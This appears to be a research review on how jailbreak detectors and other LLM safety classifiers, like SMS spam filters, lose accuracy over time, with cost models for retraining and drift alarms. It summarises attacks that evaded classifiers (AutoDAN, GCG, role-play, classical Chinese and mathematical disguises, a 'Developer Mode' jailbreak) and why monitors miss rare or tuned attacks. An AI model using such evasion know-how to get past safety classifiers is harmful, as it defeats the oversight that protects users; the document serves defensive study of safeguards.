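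The 2012 version suggests much faster decay. It lost 23 points of recall by early 2018, or about 4 points a year if age caused the whole drop. That rate is almost certainly too high, because much else had changed too. For a filter built on a pretrained language model, the evidence is therefore compatible with a loss of anywhere from about 0.2 to 4 points of recall a year, as long as spammers don't adopt a disguise it can't handle. Older kinds of model may decay much faster.

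Even slow decay can justify retraining. In early 2022, the filter's 2018 version missed 1.3% of spam, while the 2021 version missed 0.15%. At those rates, out of every million spam texts, 13,000 would get past the older version and 1,500 would get past the newer one. However, the newer version may also have flagged more legitimate messages.

However, these rates don't justify very frequent retraining. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on scam texts, describes a proposed system in which phones retrain a shared filter every 15 days. A filter that loses 4 points a year would lose less than 0.2 points in that time. Retraining this often makes more sense as protection against a sudden new campaign or disguise, but only if examples of it reach the training data in time.

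Breadth of training data may matter as much as freshness because input drift does the most harm when new messages are unlike anything the filter trained on. Besides adding newer data, an operator can cover more kinds of message by adding spam from other countries, spam disguised in other ways, and many more kinds of legitimate message. In *SpamDam*, training on a few thousand newer messages from 20 phone users made the filter worse at catching later spam, while training on ordinary tweets removed nearly all its false alarms. A filter retrained every week on one narrow stream of complaints will be up to date but may still misclassify the same kinds of message.

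Pritom and colleagues found that public collections of scam texts are often limited in size, variety and the period they cover. To measure decay properly, researchers would need spam and legitimate messages from the same stream, in chronological order, and would have to hold the false positive rate fixed. *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models* (2026) describes data that comes close to this: 43,741 real outgoing texts, each with a timestamp and a label based on the phone company's delivery decision. These labels can change when the company changes its own filter, so some apparent decay could come from changes in labeling. The paper leaves a comparison of its models on a single time-ordered split for future work.

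## Do classifiers that guard language models decay in the same way?

Researchers have come closer to a proper ageing test for jailbreak detectors than for filters of spam texts. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) combined jailbreaks and harmless chatbot prompts from the same ten months of 2023, kept them in date order, and compared detectors at fixed false positive rates. One detector, trained on the first month and never retrained, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

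That is a loss of about 7 percentage points of recall a year, faster than even the highest estimate for the text-message filter. But weekly retraining kept recall at 99.7%, and the detector could produce the labels for retraining itself. If the same were true of deployed safety classifiers, keeping one current would take little more than computing time. There are several reasons to doubt that it is, some of which come from how Piet and colleagues built their data.

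### Ten months of jailbreaks

The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, dated February to December 2023. The jailbreaks are universal, meaning the same text works for many harmful requests. One popular example tells ChatGPT to act as if a "Developer Mode" were switched on, and leaves a gap at the end for the user's request.

The benign prompts come from WildChat. Nobody had filtered WildChat for attacks, so Piet and colleagues read 1,200 of its prompts that had led a language model to give a toxic response, and found 54 more jailbreaks.

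About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. Piet and colleagues kept only about a third of the 2,674 distinct posts labelled as jailbreaks in an earlier collection. Many of the rest were long role-play stories designed to produce one kind of explicit content, so nobody could reuse them for other requests.

The other 3,000 or so are simulated. Users of the website JailbreakChat voted for the jailbreaks that worked, and archived copies of the site from 2023 list 76 that suited the study. For each day, the researchers drew ten at random from those that had already become popular. About half the draws favoured jailbreaks with many votes, to imitate newcomers, and the rest favoured those gaining votes quickly, to imitate experienced users. The researchers then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak they drew.

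### Retraining with and without true labels

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small open language model, Llama-3.2-3B, as the detector, using the first month's prompts and their correct labels. They tried two ways of retraining it every week. One used correct labels for all the new prompts, which would be far too expensive in practice. In the other, called self-training, the current version labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on everything so far as if those labels were correct.

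The table shows recall in per cent over the whole period.

| | At a 1% false positive rate | At a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0 | 95.8 |
| Weekly, true labels | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Weekly, self-training | 99.8 | 99.7 |

Piet and colleagues repeated this experiment ten times with different random seeds. The results varied by about 2 points either way without retraining and by less than 0.1 with it. So retraining probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

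In the last month, the untouched detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks at the stricter false positive rate, and the self-trained one caught 99.7%. If the jailbreaks were spread evenly over the year, that month had about 390, of which the untouched detector missed about 21 and the self-trained one about 1. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) cites the study as evidence that detectors can degrade substantially when attacks change. But the dataset reuses a small set of jailbreak texts, so one or two that became popular late in the year could account for most of the 21 misses.

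### Weekly or monthly?

When the classifier started with a month of correct labels, the interval between self-training rounds made no visible difference. A classifier that self-trained once a month also caught 99.7% of the last month's jailbreaks.

The interval mattered much more when the researchers started with only one week of correct labels, which probably included fewer than a hundred jailbreaks. The next table gives recall over the whole period at a false positive rate of 0.3%, because the self-trained detector could no longer reach 0.1%.

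| Retraining interval | True labels | Self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 99.8 | 97.3 |
| Monthly | 99.8 | 95.6 |
| Every two months | 99.6 | 95.5 |
| Never | 95.5 | 95.5 |

With true labels, performance dropped by only 0.2 points even when the detector was refreshed every two months, but with self-training, a monthly refresh was hardly better than none. A longer interval gives the traffic more time to change before the detector labels it, so more of the labels are likely to be wrong, and the next version is trained on those errors.

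At a false positive rate of 1%, self-training from one week of labels did worse than no retraining. Recall was 97.5% with weekly retraining and 96.7% with monthly retraining, compared with 98.0% without retraining. Piet and colleagues ran each interval experiment only once, so differences of about a percentage point may be due to chance. The advantage of true labels over self-training is larger and appears at every interval.

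They also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about. Using the most uncertain half of the data lowered recall from 99.8% to 97.8%, again slightly below the recall without retraining. The best filters in the TREC spam tests also requested labels for the messages they were least certain about, but the organisers gave them correct labels. A self-training detector uses its own predictions as labels, and these are least accurate near the threshold.

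Models that took less compute to train also depended more on true labels. In one variant, the researchers left the language model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it, similar to an activation probe. Weekly retraining with true labels raised its recall from 96.4% to 99.9%, but self-training lowered it to 95.6%. Operators who want to refresh a probe this way should first check that their labels are accurate enough.

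### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

Piet and colleagues then tested the retrained detector on two kinds of attack absent from its training data, AutoDAN and GCG. Both are programs that search for text that gets past a model's safety training. The researchers combined the programs' output with 50 harmful requests to make 1,600 AutoDAN prompts and 1,200 GCG prompts. About three-quarters of these led to a harmful response. Of the prompts that did, the detector caught only 10% from AutoDAN and 14% from GCG.

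A second system, which the researchers call active monitoring, did much better because it tests what a prompt does to a language model. It works in several steps:

1. It checks whether the guarded model's response was harmful, and ignores the prompt if not.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request that came with it.
3. The system combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small language model.
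4. If the responses cover at least five types of harm, it counts the prompt as a jailbreak.

This system caught 51% of the harmful AutoDAN cases and 79% of the harmful GCG cases. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses, at a false positive rate of 1%, a worse result than the retrained detector's. It also can't start until a harmful response has been produced, so it is better suited to finding new attacks than to blocking them. The attacks it finds could be used to train the detector.

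Without such a system, self-training could make the problem worse. The detector missed about nine in ten of the AutoDAN and GCG prompts, so it would have added those it missed to its training data as harmless. Retraining more often would only have taught it this mistake sooner. Keeping only high-confidence labels may not help much either, because confidence scores can become unreliable under attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, cites earlier work in which, on jailbreaks, guard models' confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy.

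Other evidence also suggests that an attack's age matters less than its similarity to the training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) removed one type of jailbreak at a time from a classifier's training data, then tested the classifier on that type. The classifier did almost perfectly on three types that closely resembled others in the remaining data. The more distinct a type was, the less likely the classifier was to catch it.

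### Was the drift slow because of the sampling?

Piet and colleagues attribute the success of self-training to slow drift, but their method of simulating most of the jailbreaks probably slowed the drift. They made 3,000 draws from 76 jailbreaks, so each appeared about 40 times on average, with only the harmful request changed. Once a detector has learned to recognise one copy, it should easily recognise the others. Half the draws also favoured jailbreaks with high vote totals, which build up gradually, so older popular jailbreaks kept reappearing.

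The test was made harder by allowing a jailbreak into the sample only from the day its vote count peaked. The detector therefore often had no earlier examples to learn from when a jailbreak appeared at the height of its popularity. Still, the pool was small, and real users can edit a jailbreak before they paste it. Separate results for the 900 jailbreaks that people had actually posted would better show how fast attacks change.

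Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. But Gmail's engineers found that spammers respond to filters, and someone whose jailbreak is blocked can reword it. The 5.5% miss rate therefore measures how far a detector falls behind as jailbreak trends change. The detector would probably fall behind faster if people were testing prompts against it every day.

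Piet and colleagues also exclude label drift by assuming that the correct label of a prompt never changes. This assumption is reasonable for universal jailbreaks, which are attempts to break the rules whatever the rules are, but less reasonable for a classifier that has to decide which biology questions are acceptable.

### Self-training when jailbreaks are rare

About one in six prompts in the dataset is a jailbreak. At 99.7% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, the detector catches about 3,888 jailbreaks and wrongly flags about 20 benign prompts. This means 99.5% of its flags are correct, which makes them excellent training labels.

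Now suppose that only one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak. This is an invented figure, but something like it seems plausible for a general chatbot. A million prompts would then contain 100 jailbreaks, and the same detector would catch nearly all of them. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign prompts. Only about 9% of its flags would be correct:

(0.0001 × 0.997) / (0.0001 × 0.997 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09.

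If the operator used these flags as training labels, ten out of eleven prompts newly labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless. The first month of the dataset contains perhaps 390 correctly labelled jailbreaks. After a million new prompts, which a busy service might receive within hours, the mislabelled prompts would outnumber those 390 by more than two to one.

It's hard to say how much damage this would do. The current version already flags those 1,000 prompts, so a new version that only copied its decisions would be no worse. But the new version might learn to flag similar prompts too. If the mistakes include harmless requests for role-play, for example, it could start flagging more of them, and those flags could become training data for the version after that. Legitimate users would get more and more refusals, but the error rate measured against the detector's own labels would not rise.

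Jailbreaks are so rare that almost all "harmless" labels would still be correct. But nearly every example of a new kind of attack could be mislabeled, and the overall accuracy would not show it.

An operator could require a much higher score before using a prompt as a training example of a jailbreak. For 90% of those examples to actually be jailbreaks at this prevalence and recall, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 90,000. The dataset has too few benign prompts to measure a rate that low. It is also too small to repeat the experiment at a realistic prevalence. At one jailbreak per 10,000 prompts, a test using all 19,650 benign prompts would include only two jailbreaks.

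Self-training worked in this study, but that doesn't show it would work on ordinary chatbot traffic, where jailbreaks are rarer. The results with true labels carry over better because those labels stay correct when jailbreaks are rare, although finding enough jailbreaks to label then takes much more work.

### Classifiers that fail on the first day

A classifier can also perform poorly as soon as it is deployed, before the traffic changes. In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) used 40,000 Reddit posts to build a classifier that detects text about self-harm. The positive examples came from a forum about suicide and the negative ones from a forum for teenagers. On held-out Reddit posts, the classifier missed 4.0% of the self-harm posts and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the others.

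They then tested the classifier on 20,000 prompts and responses from internal logs of people using language models. It missed 64% of the self-harm texts. The published percentages are consistent with it catching 32 of 89 such texts and wrongly flagging 74 other texts.

This classifier's false positive rate was lower on the logs than on Reddit, at about 0.4%, although Zhang and Ren say that false refusals made such classifiers almost unusable. Only 30% of its flags on the logs were correct, compared with 98% on Reddit, because self-harm was much rarer in the logs. Unlike this drop, the increase in misses was a real loss of accuracy.

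Part of the reason may be that language models write differently from people on Reddit. When Zhang and Ren had a program paraphrase the Reddit test posts, the miss rate rose from 4% to 30%. But the program sometimes dropped whole sentences, so it may have removed some of the evidence of self-harm as well as changing the style.

The other likely reason is that the logs covered far more subjects than two Reddit forums. Zhang and Ren collected harmless texts that the classifier had wrongly flagged in the logs, and retrained it with these as a separate class. The new version missed only 6.7% of the self-harm texts in the logs and wrongly flagged 0.09% of the others. Zhang and Ren don't mention removing the retraining texts from the test, so some may have been in both, which would make the false positive rate look too low.

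It's surprising that harmless examples reduced the misses so much. Perhaps the first version had mainly learned to tell the two forums apart, and the new examples forced it to learn more about self-harm itself. In any case, this refresh corrected a fault present from the start. An operator who first checked the classifier six months after launch could easily have mistaken it for drift.

A detector's threshold can also be wrong from the first day of use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal states. They set each threshold so that the detector would flag 5% of prompts from a tidy collection of harmless instructions, then applied the same threshold to prompts from real chatbot users. A detector called MTK wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real prompts, depending on the language model. A simple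 activation probe flagged between 12.4% and 19.8%.

Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positive rates back to around 5%, but it lowered the probe's average recall over twelve families of jailbreak from 77–95% to 40–71%. The high recall had depended partly on flagging too many harmless prompts. This loss is much larger than the one caused by nine months of drift in the study by Piet and colleagues, and it came entirely from the choice of harmless prompts used to set the threshold.

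Standard test sets can hide such problems when they resemble the training data too closely. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports on a malicious-prompt classifier that also used a model's activations. The classifier scored a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 0.3% of pairs when the test prompts were new but came from the same collections as the training data, and in 8.8% when they came from collections left out of training entirely.

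Prompts written specially for a test can be harder still. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B, a downloadable safety classifier, was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on 145 newly written prompts than on 1,300 public ones. The public prompts tended to be openly harmful, while the new ones disguised their purpose with a plausible context. Because the new prompts were also harder, the gap doesn't measure how fast the classifier decays.

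### Tests on later traffic in 2026

Tests on traffic more recent than the training data are still rare, and a test labelled "temporal" may not be one. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) simulates a "temporal" change by placing jailbreaks from public collections after 500 harmless prompts, without sorting them by date.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared results for 22 systems from two rounds of testing about six months apart. Recall on harmful requests changed by no more than two percentage points for 17 of them. The test prompts were largely the same both times, so the comparison mainly shows whether the systems themselves had changed and provides little evidence about drift. Most of the larger differences came from changes in the testing software. However, the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged by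 Lakera Guard, a commercial service, rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, probably because its vendor had updated it. Customers who rent a classifier may therefore receive updates they didn't request.

The best recent evidence comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a safety classifier that Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, put into service on March 30, 2026. Over the next two months or so, Sangfor's staff identified 15 kinds of threat that the classifier handled badly. Ming and colleagues built test sets for six of these, mostly from real traffic between April and June, and retrained the classifier for each threat in turn.

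The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100. The table includes Qwen3Guard-8B, which was not retrained, for comparison.

| New threat | Sangfor, March version | Sangfor, after retraining for this threat | Qwen3Guard-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 93.4 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 99.0 | 21.2 |
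| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 55.4 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 63.2 |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 86.3 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 77.6 |

These scores don't show how much worse the March version became on average, because Ming and colleagues chose threats already known to cause trouble. Three of the six threats are also new subjects rather than new ways to disguise old ones. Policies differ on which statements about disputed territories are allowed, so Qwen3Guard's low score on that subject may reflect a different policy more than a failure to detect violations.

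A new style of prompt can also cause false alarms. On role-play prompts, the March version caught 97.4% of the harmful ones but wrongly flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. An operator who tracked only missed attacks would have thought the classifier was working well.

General benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the problem either. On six older public test sets, the March version's average F1 score was about 85 and the last retrained version's was about 87, yet the March version scored below 75 on five of the six new threats.

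Retraining for one threat also helped little against the next. The March version scored 58.0 on requests disguised in mathematical symbols. After five rounds of retraining for other threats, the score had risen only to 68.7. It reached 97.0 once the training data included that disguise.

Retraining for one attack can reduce protection against others. MTK compares each prompt to a set of examples, and Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of these with jailbreaks of a type that it had been missing. With the language model Llama-3, recall for that type rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average recall for eleven other types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, recall for the other types fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and recall for the added type did not improve. Sangfor guards against this by retraining on data from all earlier rounds and testing each new version on the old threats before release.

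## Should retraining follow a calendar or an alarm?

Sangfor retrained its classifier when staff found threats that it handled badly, while Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector every week whether or not anything had changed. Operators can also use a drift detector to react to change without waiting for staff to notice it. This is a statistical test that compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. Some drift detectors track the classifier's errors, so they need correct labels. Others track only the messages or their scores, which takes much less work but can easily miss a change in rare misuse.

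### Alarms based on errors

The Page-Hinkley test adds up small drops in performance until the total passes a limit. Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models*, applied it to programs that detect malicious phone apps. They measured performance A in each quarter as the average of two shares: the malicious apps caught and the harmless apps passed. The test keeps a running total C, which starts at 0. In quarter n,

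Cₙ = min(0, Cₙ₋₁ + Aₙ − average of all earlier A),

and the alarm goes off when Cₙ falls below −λ. They set λ at 0.02.

Suppose A is 0.900, 0.900, 0.890 and 0.885 in four successive quarters. The third is 0.010 below the average of the first two, so C becomes −0.010. The fourth is about 0.012 below the average of the first three, which takes C to −0.022 and sets off the alarm. Good quarters can bring C back to 0 but no higher, so a long run of good quarters can't hide a later decline. After an alarm, the operator retrains and the test starts again.

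The alarm limit is hard to set when the class of interest is rare. The Android test data had only 30 malicious apps a quarter, so missing one more lowered A by 1.7 percentage points. Two extra misses in one quarter could set off the alarm, and that could easily happen by chance.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, doesn't need fixed periods. It keeps a list of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, and tries different ways of splitting the list into an older part of n₀ results and a newer part of n₁. It signals drift if the error rates of the two parts differ by more than

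ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = n₀n₁/n.

It then drops the older results. A smaller δ means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

ADWIN needs a lot of labels. In the ten-month jailbreak study, the miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. With δ at 0.002, ADWIN would need about 6,000 labelled jailbreaks on each side of the split to detect that rise, and the whole study had 3,900. A common variant that accounts for the variance of the errors would need about 1,200 on each side.

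### Alarms based on messages or scores

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, or KS test, compares two sets of scores without labels. For every possible score x, it takes the share of older messages that score x or less, F_old(x), and the same share for recent messages, F_new(x). The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|.

If 95% of older messages score below 0.1 but only 80% of recent ones do, D is at least 0.15.

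Leong used this test to monitor four safety classifiers. Leong ran it on 50 streams of harmless prompts in which nothing changed, and set the alarm limit at the 97th percentile of the largest D from each stream. With a window of 100 prompts, the alarm went off an average of about 40 prompts after a change. But the change was very large, because every prompt after it came from a new and mostly harmful collection.

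The population stability index also needs no labels. The operator divides the scores into bins and finds the share of older messages, p, and of recent messages, q, in each bin. The index is the sum over all bins of

(q − p) × ln(q/p).

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one.

Both measures are nearly useless for detecting changes in rare misuse. Suppose violations double from 1 to 2 in every 10,000 messages. Even if the classifier gives every violation a high score and everything else a low one, D is only 0.0001. The KS test would need about 370 million messages in each window to distinguish that from chance at the usual 5% level. With one bin for high scores and one for low scores, the stability index is about 0.00007, more than a thousand times below the threshold for a change.

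Counting flags works much better. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a million messages would produce about 1,100 flags before the doubling and 1,200 after it. Chance would typically move that count by about 33, so the operator would probably notice the increase. But the count rises only because the classifier catches the extra violations, so a new attack that it misses would not raise the count.

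Leong found the same problem with 22 prompts tuned to fool one of the classifiers. The KS test on that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs because the classifier scored most of them as safe. Confidence scores can also stay high when the guarded model is updated and the classifier's accuracy falls sharply.

Some tests are more sensitive than KS. In a simulation by Leong, the KS test reliably detected a change only after about 20% of the traffic had changed. CUSUM, which adds up deviations much as Page-Hinkley does, needed only 4%, though that is still 400 messages in 10,000, and detection took about 930 prompts.

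More varied harmless prompts can also set off these alarms. When Leong added code, creative writing and longer conversations to the harmless prompts, the KS test's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator should therefore calibrate the alarm on the service's own traffic, including traffic from weekends and school terms.

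### Can an alarm reset the threshold by itself?

Retraining takes time, so Leong also tested a way to adjust a classifier's cut-off as soon as an alarm goes off, without new labels. It uses conformal prediction, a method for deciding which labels are plausible for a message:

1. The operator takes a set of old prompts with correct labels. Each gets an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
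2. The cut-off q is the value that about 90% of these error scores don't exceed.
3. For a new prompt, the system tries both labels, "harmful" and "harmless". A label fits if its error score is at most q. If exactly one label fits, the system uses it. If both or neither fit, the system abstains, and a person could then review the prompt.
4. After an alarm, a small model learns to tell old prompts from new ones. It gives each old prompt a weight w, an estimate of how much more common such prompts are in the new traffic than in the old. Leong limited w to between 0.1 and 10.
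5. The system recalculates q using these weights, so old prompts that resemble the new traffic count for more.

Weighting the old prompts barely changed anything for three of the four classifiers. The small model worked from embeddings, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represent each prompt, and could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. Nearly every old prompt therefore got the minimum weight, and equal weights leave the cut-off almost where it was. Compressing each embedding to 32 numbers helped. For Llama Guard, the share of prompts whose correct label met the cut-off rose from 55.5% to 88.5% on a collection of jailbreaks.

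That share, called coverage, can rise even if no decision improves. Suppose the cut-off moves from 0.2 to 0.8, and a prompt has a 50% chance of being harmful. Neither label fitted the prompt at the old cut-off, and both fit at the new one. The system abstains in both cases, but the prompt now counts as covered because one of the two fitting labels is correct. Leong didn't measure how often the system abstained. The test was also artificial, since the old labelled prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful. An operator who wants to reset a threshold would do better to label a sample of current traffic.

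### Trials of calendars and alarms

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining policies in 3,933 simulated runs. Each policy allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and each new model took some time to train and deploy. In the main simulation, the correct way to label the data changed halfway through a stream of 10,000 examples. The table shows percentage accuracy after the change for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

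| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Retrain when recent errors exceed a limit | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| Retrain when ADWIN signals drift | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The schedule clearly beat the alarms when the data changed suddenly or gradually. The error limit was too sensitive. When deployment was fast, random variation triggered it so often that it used its entire retraining budget before the change. ADWIN was not sensitive enough and used only 30% of its budget under gradual change. The alarms did slightly better when the data kept switching back and forth, but that difference could be due to chance.

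The fixed budget probably makes alarms look worse than they would be in practice, because an operator who has wasted a few retrainings on false alarms can usually run one more when a real attack arrives. The simulated change was also label drift, and a company that causes such drift by rewriting its own policy doesn't need a statistical test to detect it.

Dasari also let some models learn from every example as it arrived. For those models, none of the retraining policies made a practically significant difference. But they received the correct label immediately after every prediction, which no chatbot operator can expect.

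Alarms did better in two studies of Android malware. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell one malware family from another, and split one family's samples by date into batches of 50. Their best alarm needed no labels. It draws a boundary around most of the samples in one batch, then signals drift if the ratio of samples outside to samples inside changes enough in a later batch. A small neural network reached 82.5% accuracy without retraining, 96.7% when retrained on every batch, and 94.9% when retrained only after alarms, which avoided about 65% of the retrainings.

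These figures are optimistic because Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the classifiers on the test samples, and they call the result an upper bound. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) had found that alarm-driven retraining was generally within 1% of scheduled retraining. Their result is weak confirmation because they used the same data collection and a similar method.

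Drift was also easier for the alarm to detect than it would be in a chatbot, because the batches it monitored contained only malware from one family. In chatbot traffic, thousands of harmless messages would hide a change in the violations. An operator could reduce this problem by testing only the flagged messages for drift, but that would again leave out the attacks the classifier misses.

In the other study, Molina-Coronado and colleagues tested three malware detectors on apps from 2013 to 2019. A quarterly schedule required 28 retrainings per detector. With the Page-Hinkley alarm, one detector needed 8 and the other two needed 7 each, or about one a year. Performance was 2.3% lower on average than with the schedule. But the alarm did not reduce labelling, because the researchers still needed correct labels every quarter, so an operator whose main expense is expert labels would have saved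 little.

Label-free alarms can miss a drop in performance or go off too often. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used KS tests to decide when to retrain models that predict computer failures. With a well-chosen test, they used up to 40% less energy than with a schedule. On one dataset, however, a test on all the inputs never gave an alarm, even though the model did at least 4 percentage points worse than the retrained ones. On another, two versions of the test gave so many alarms that they used more energy than the schedule did. Dasari found that the distribution of 190 of the 428 input features in a collection of card transactions had shifted, but the classifier's performance didn't consistently get worse.

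More elaborate policies don't yet have good evidence behind them. Valli and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, trained a program to decide when to update a model that predicts flight delays. The program updated the model about a sixth as often as a fixed schedule did, and the model got a higher F1 score, 0.21 against 0.17. But about 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting that every flight would be late would have scored about 0.30. Because the model did worse than that under both policies, the comparison can't show which policy is best.

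For a safety classifier, this evidence favours retraining on a calendar by default. An operator should use alarms to bring a retraining forward, not to postpone one, because the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the classifier still works.

### How long should the interval be?

A simple model can turn a decay rate and some costs into a retraining interval. Suppose the miss rate rises by r each month after a retraining. Suppose also that people make N violating attempts a month, each extra miss costs c, each retraining costs K, and the operator retrains every T months.

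The extra miss rate climbs from 0 to rT between retrainings, so it averages rT/2. The extra misses then cost NcrT/2 a month, and retraining costs K/T a month. The total is

K/T + NcrT/2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative, −K/T² + Ncr/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √( 2K / (Ncr) ).

The rise in the miss rate from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months gives r = 0.0059 a month. To illustrate with invented costs, suppose there are N = 10,000 attempts a month and each retraining costs K = $20,000. If a miss costs $10, the retraining interval T is √(40,000/590), or about 8 months. If a miss costs $1,000, T is about 25 days.

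The next table shows how the answer changes with the decay rate. The first two rates are the low and high estimates for the text-message spam filter, and the last is an invented rate for a classifier under constant attack.

| Rise in miss rate | Interval if a miss costs $10 | Interval if a miss costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points a year | 49 months | 5 months |
| 4 points a year | 11 months | 33 days |
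| 0.59 points a month | 8 months | 25 days |
| 5 points a month | 3 months | 9 days |

The best interval shrinks with the square root of the cost per miss, so a cost 100 times higher makes it only ten times shorter. Retraining twice or half as often as is optimal raises the total cost by only 25%. Rough estimates are therefore good enough to choose between retraining monthly and yearly, if the model's assumptions hold.

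The formula also leaves out false alarms. If they rise steadily too, the operator can add the monthly increase in their cost to Ncr, which shortens the interval.

### Where the formula fails

**Sudden attacks.** The formula assumes that the classifier gets worse gradually. Suppose instead that one attempt in ten suddenly starts using a new jailbreak, and the classifier misses 90% of those. The jailbreak would cause 900 misses a month, compared with an average of about 24 from gradual decay on the 25-day schedule. On average, the attack would begin 12 or 13 days before the next retraining and cause about 370 misses by then. More would follow if the new training data contained no examples of it.

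An average cost per miss makes little sense if a few misses could be catastrophic. Suppose one miss in a million leads to $10 billion of damage. This adds $10,000 to the average cost of a miss and gives a retraining interval of about 8 days. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the interval is 19 hours. Nobody can estimate such a small probability accurately enough to choose between these. If the possible harm has no limit, the formula gives an interval of zero. Continuous retraining is impossible and would still leave some misses, so the operator also needs other safeguards against such harms.

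A new version is already out of date when it goes into service, because its training data ended earlier. A delay of L months adds NcrL to the monthly cost, however often the operator retrains. At $1,000 a miss, a one-month delay costs $59,000 a month, more than the roughly $49,000 that retraining and gradual decay cost together at the best retraining interval. Faster deployment could therefore save more than a better schedule would.

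The delay can also limit how often the operator retrains. In one of Dasari's settings, the schedule called for retraining every 500 steps, but each retraining took 520 steps, including deployment. Since a new one couldn't start until the last had finished, every other scheduled retraining was skipped.

Retraining can make a classifier worse, which the formula does not account for. When Molina-Coronado and colleagues retrained on only the latest 100 apps, average performance was 70%, compared with 80% when they used all the data. Adding examples of one jailbreak to the MTK detector made it worse at catching others. If there is a 10% chance that a retraining causes $100,000 of damage, its expected cost rises from $20,000 to $30,000. The best interval then grows from 25 days to 31, or from 8 months to 10.

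### Testing a new version before release

Operators can reduce the risk of new errors with regression tests, such as Sangfor's checks of each new version on old threats. The test set should include past attacks and harmless messages that an earlier version wrongly flagged, all kept out of the training data. The old and new versions classify the same messages, and the operator doesn't release the new one if it does clearly worse on any important group. With 1,000 past attacks, a fall in recall from 99% to 97% would mean 30 misses instead of 10.

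A fixed test set can't cover everything people send, so the operator can also release the new version in stages. At first it scores live messages while the old version still makes the decisions, and staff look at a sample of the messages on which the two disagree. The new version then takes over for perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and the operator switches back if something goes wrong.

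Staged release is good at catching a rise in false alarms. In a trial on 100,000 messages, an increase in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would produce about 100 extra flags. But if one message in 10,000 is a violation, the same trial contains only about 10 violations, too few to reveal a moderate fall in recall. The operator has to rely on the regression tests to detect such a fall.

A trial also adds to the deployment delay. A week of staged release before every new version would cost about $14,000 a month in extra misses, assuming each miss costs $1,000 and the classifier decays at the rate found in the jailbreak study.

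## Who labels fresh traffic when no recipient reports it?

An operator needs recent, correctly labeled examples each time it retrains a classifier. Email providers get many of these from recipients. According to Taylor and colleagues, Google defined spam in 2007 as "anything unwanted by the user", so the person bothered by a missed spam message also decides that it is spam. When a user clicks "Report Spam", the provider gets a label that is right for that user, at almost no cost.

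Chatbot operators get far fewer user reports than email providers do. A user who receives forbidden help wanted it, so they have little reason to report it. Whether it was a violation also depends on the company's policy. The operator has to look for violations itself, and every method misses some.

### Where spam reports fall short

Under Google's definition, the correct label for some messages depends on the recipient. Two people can give the same newsletter opposite labels and both be right, so one person's report may be wrong for another.

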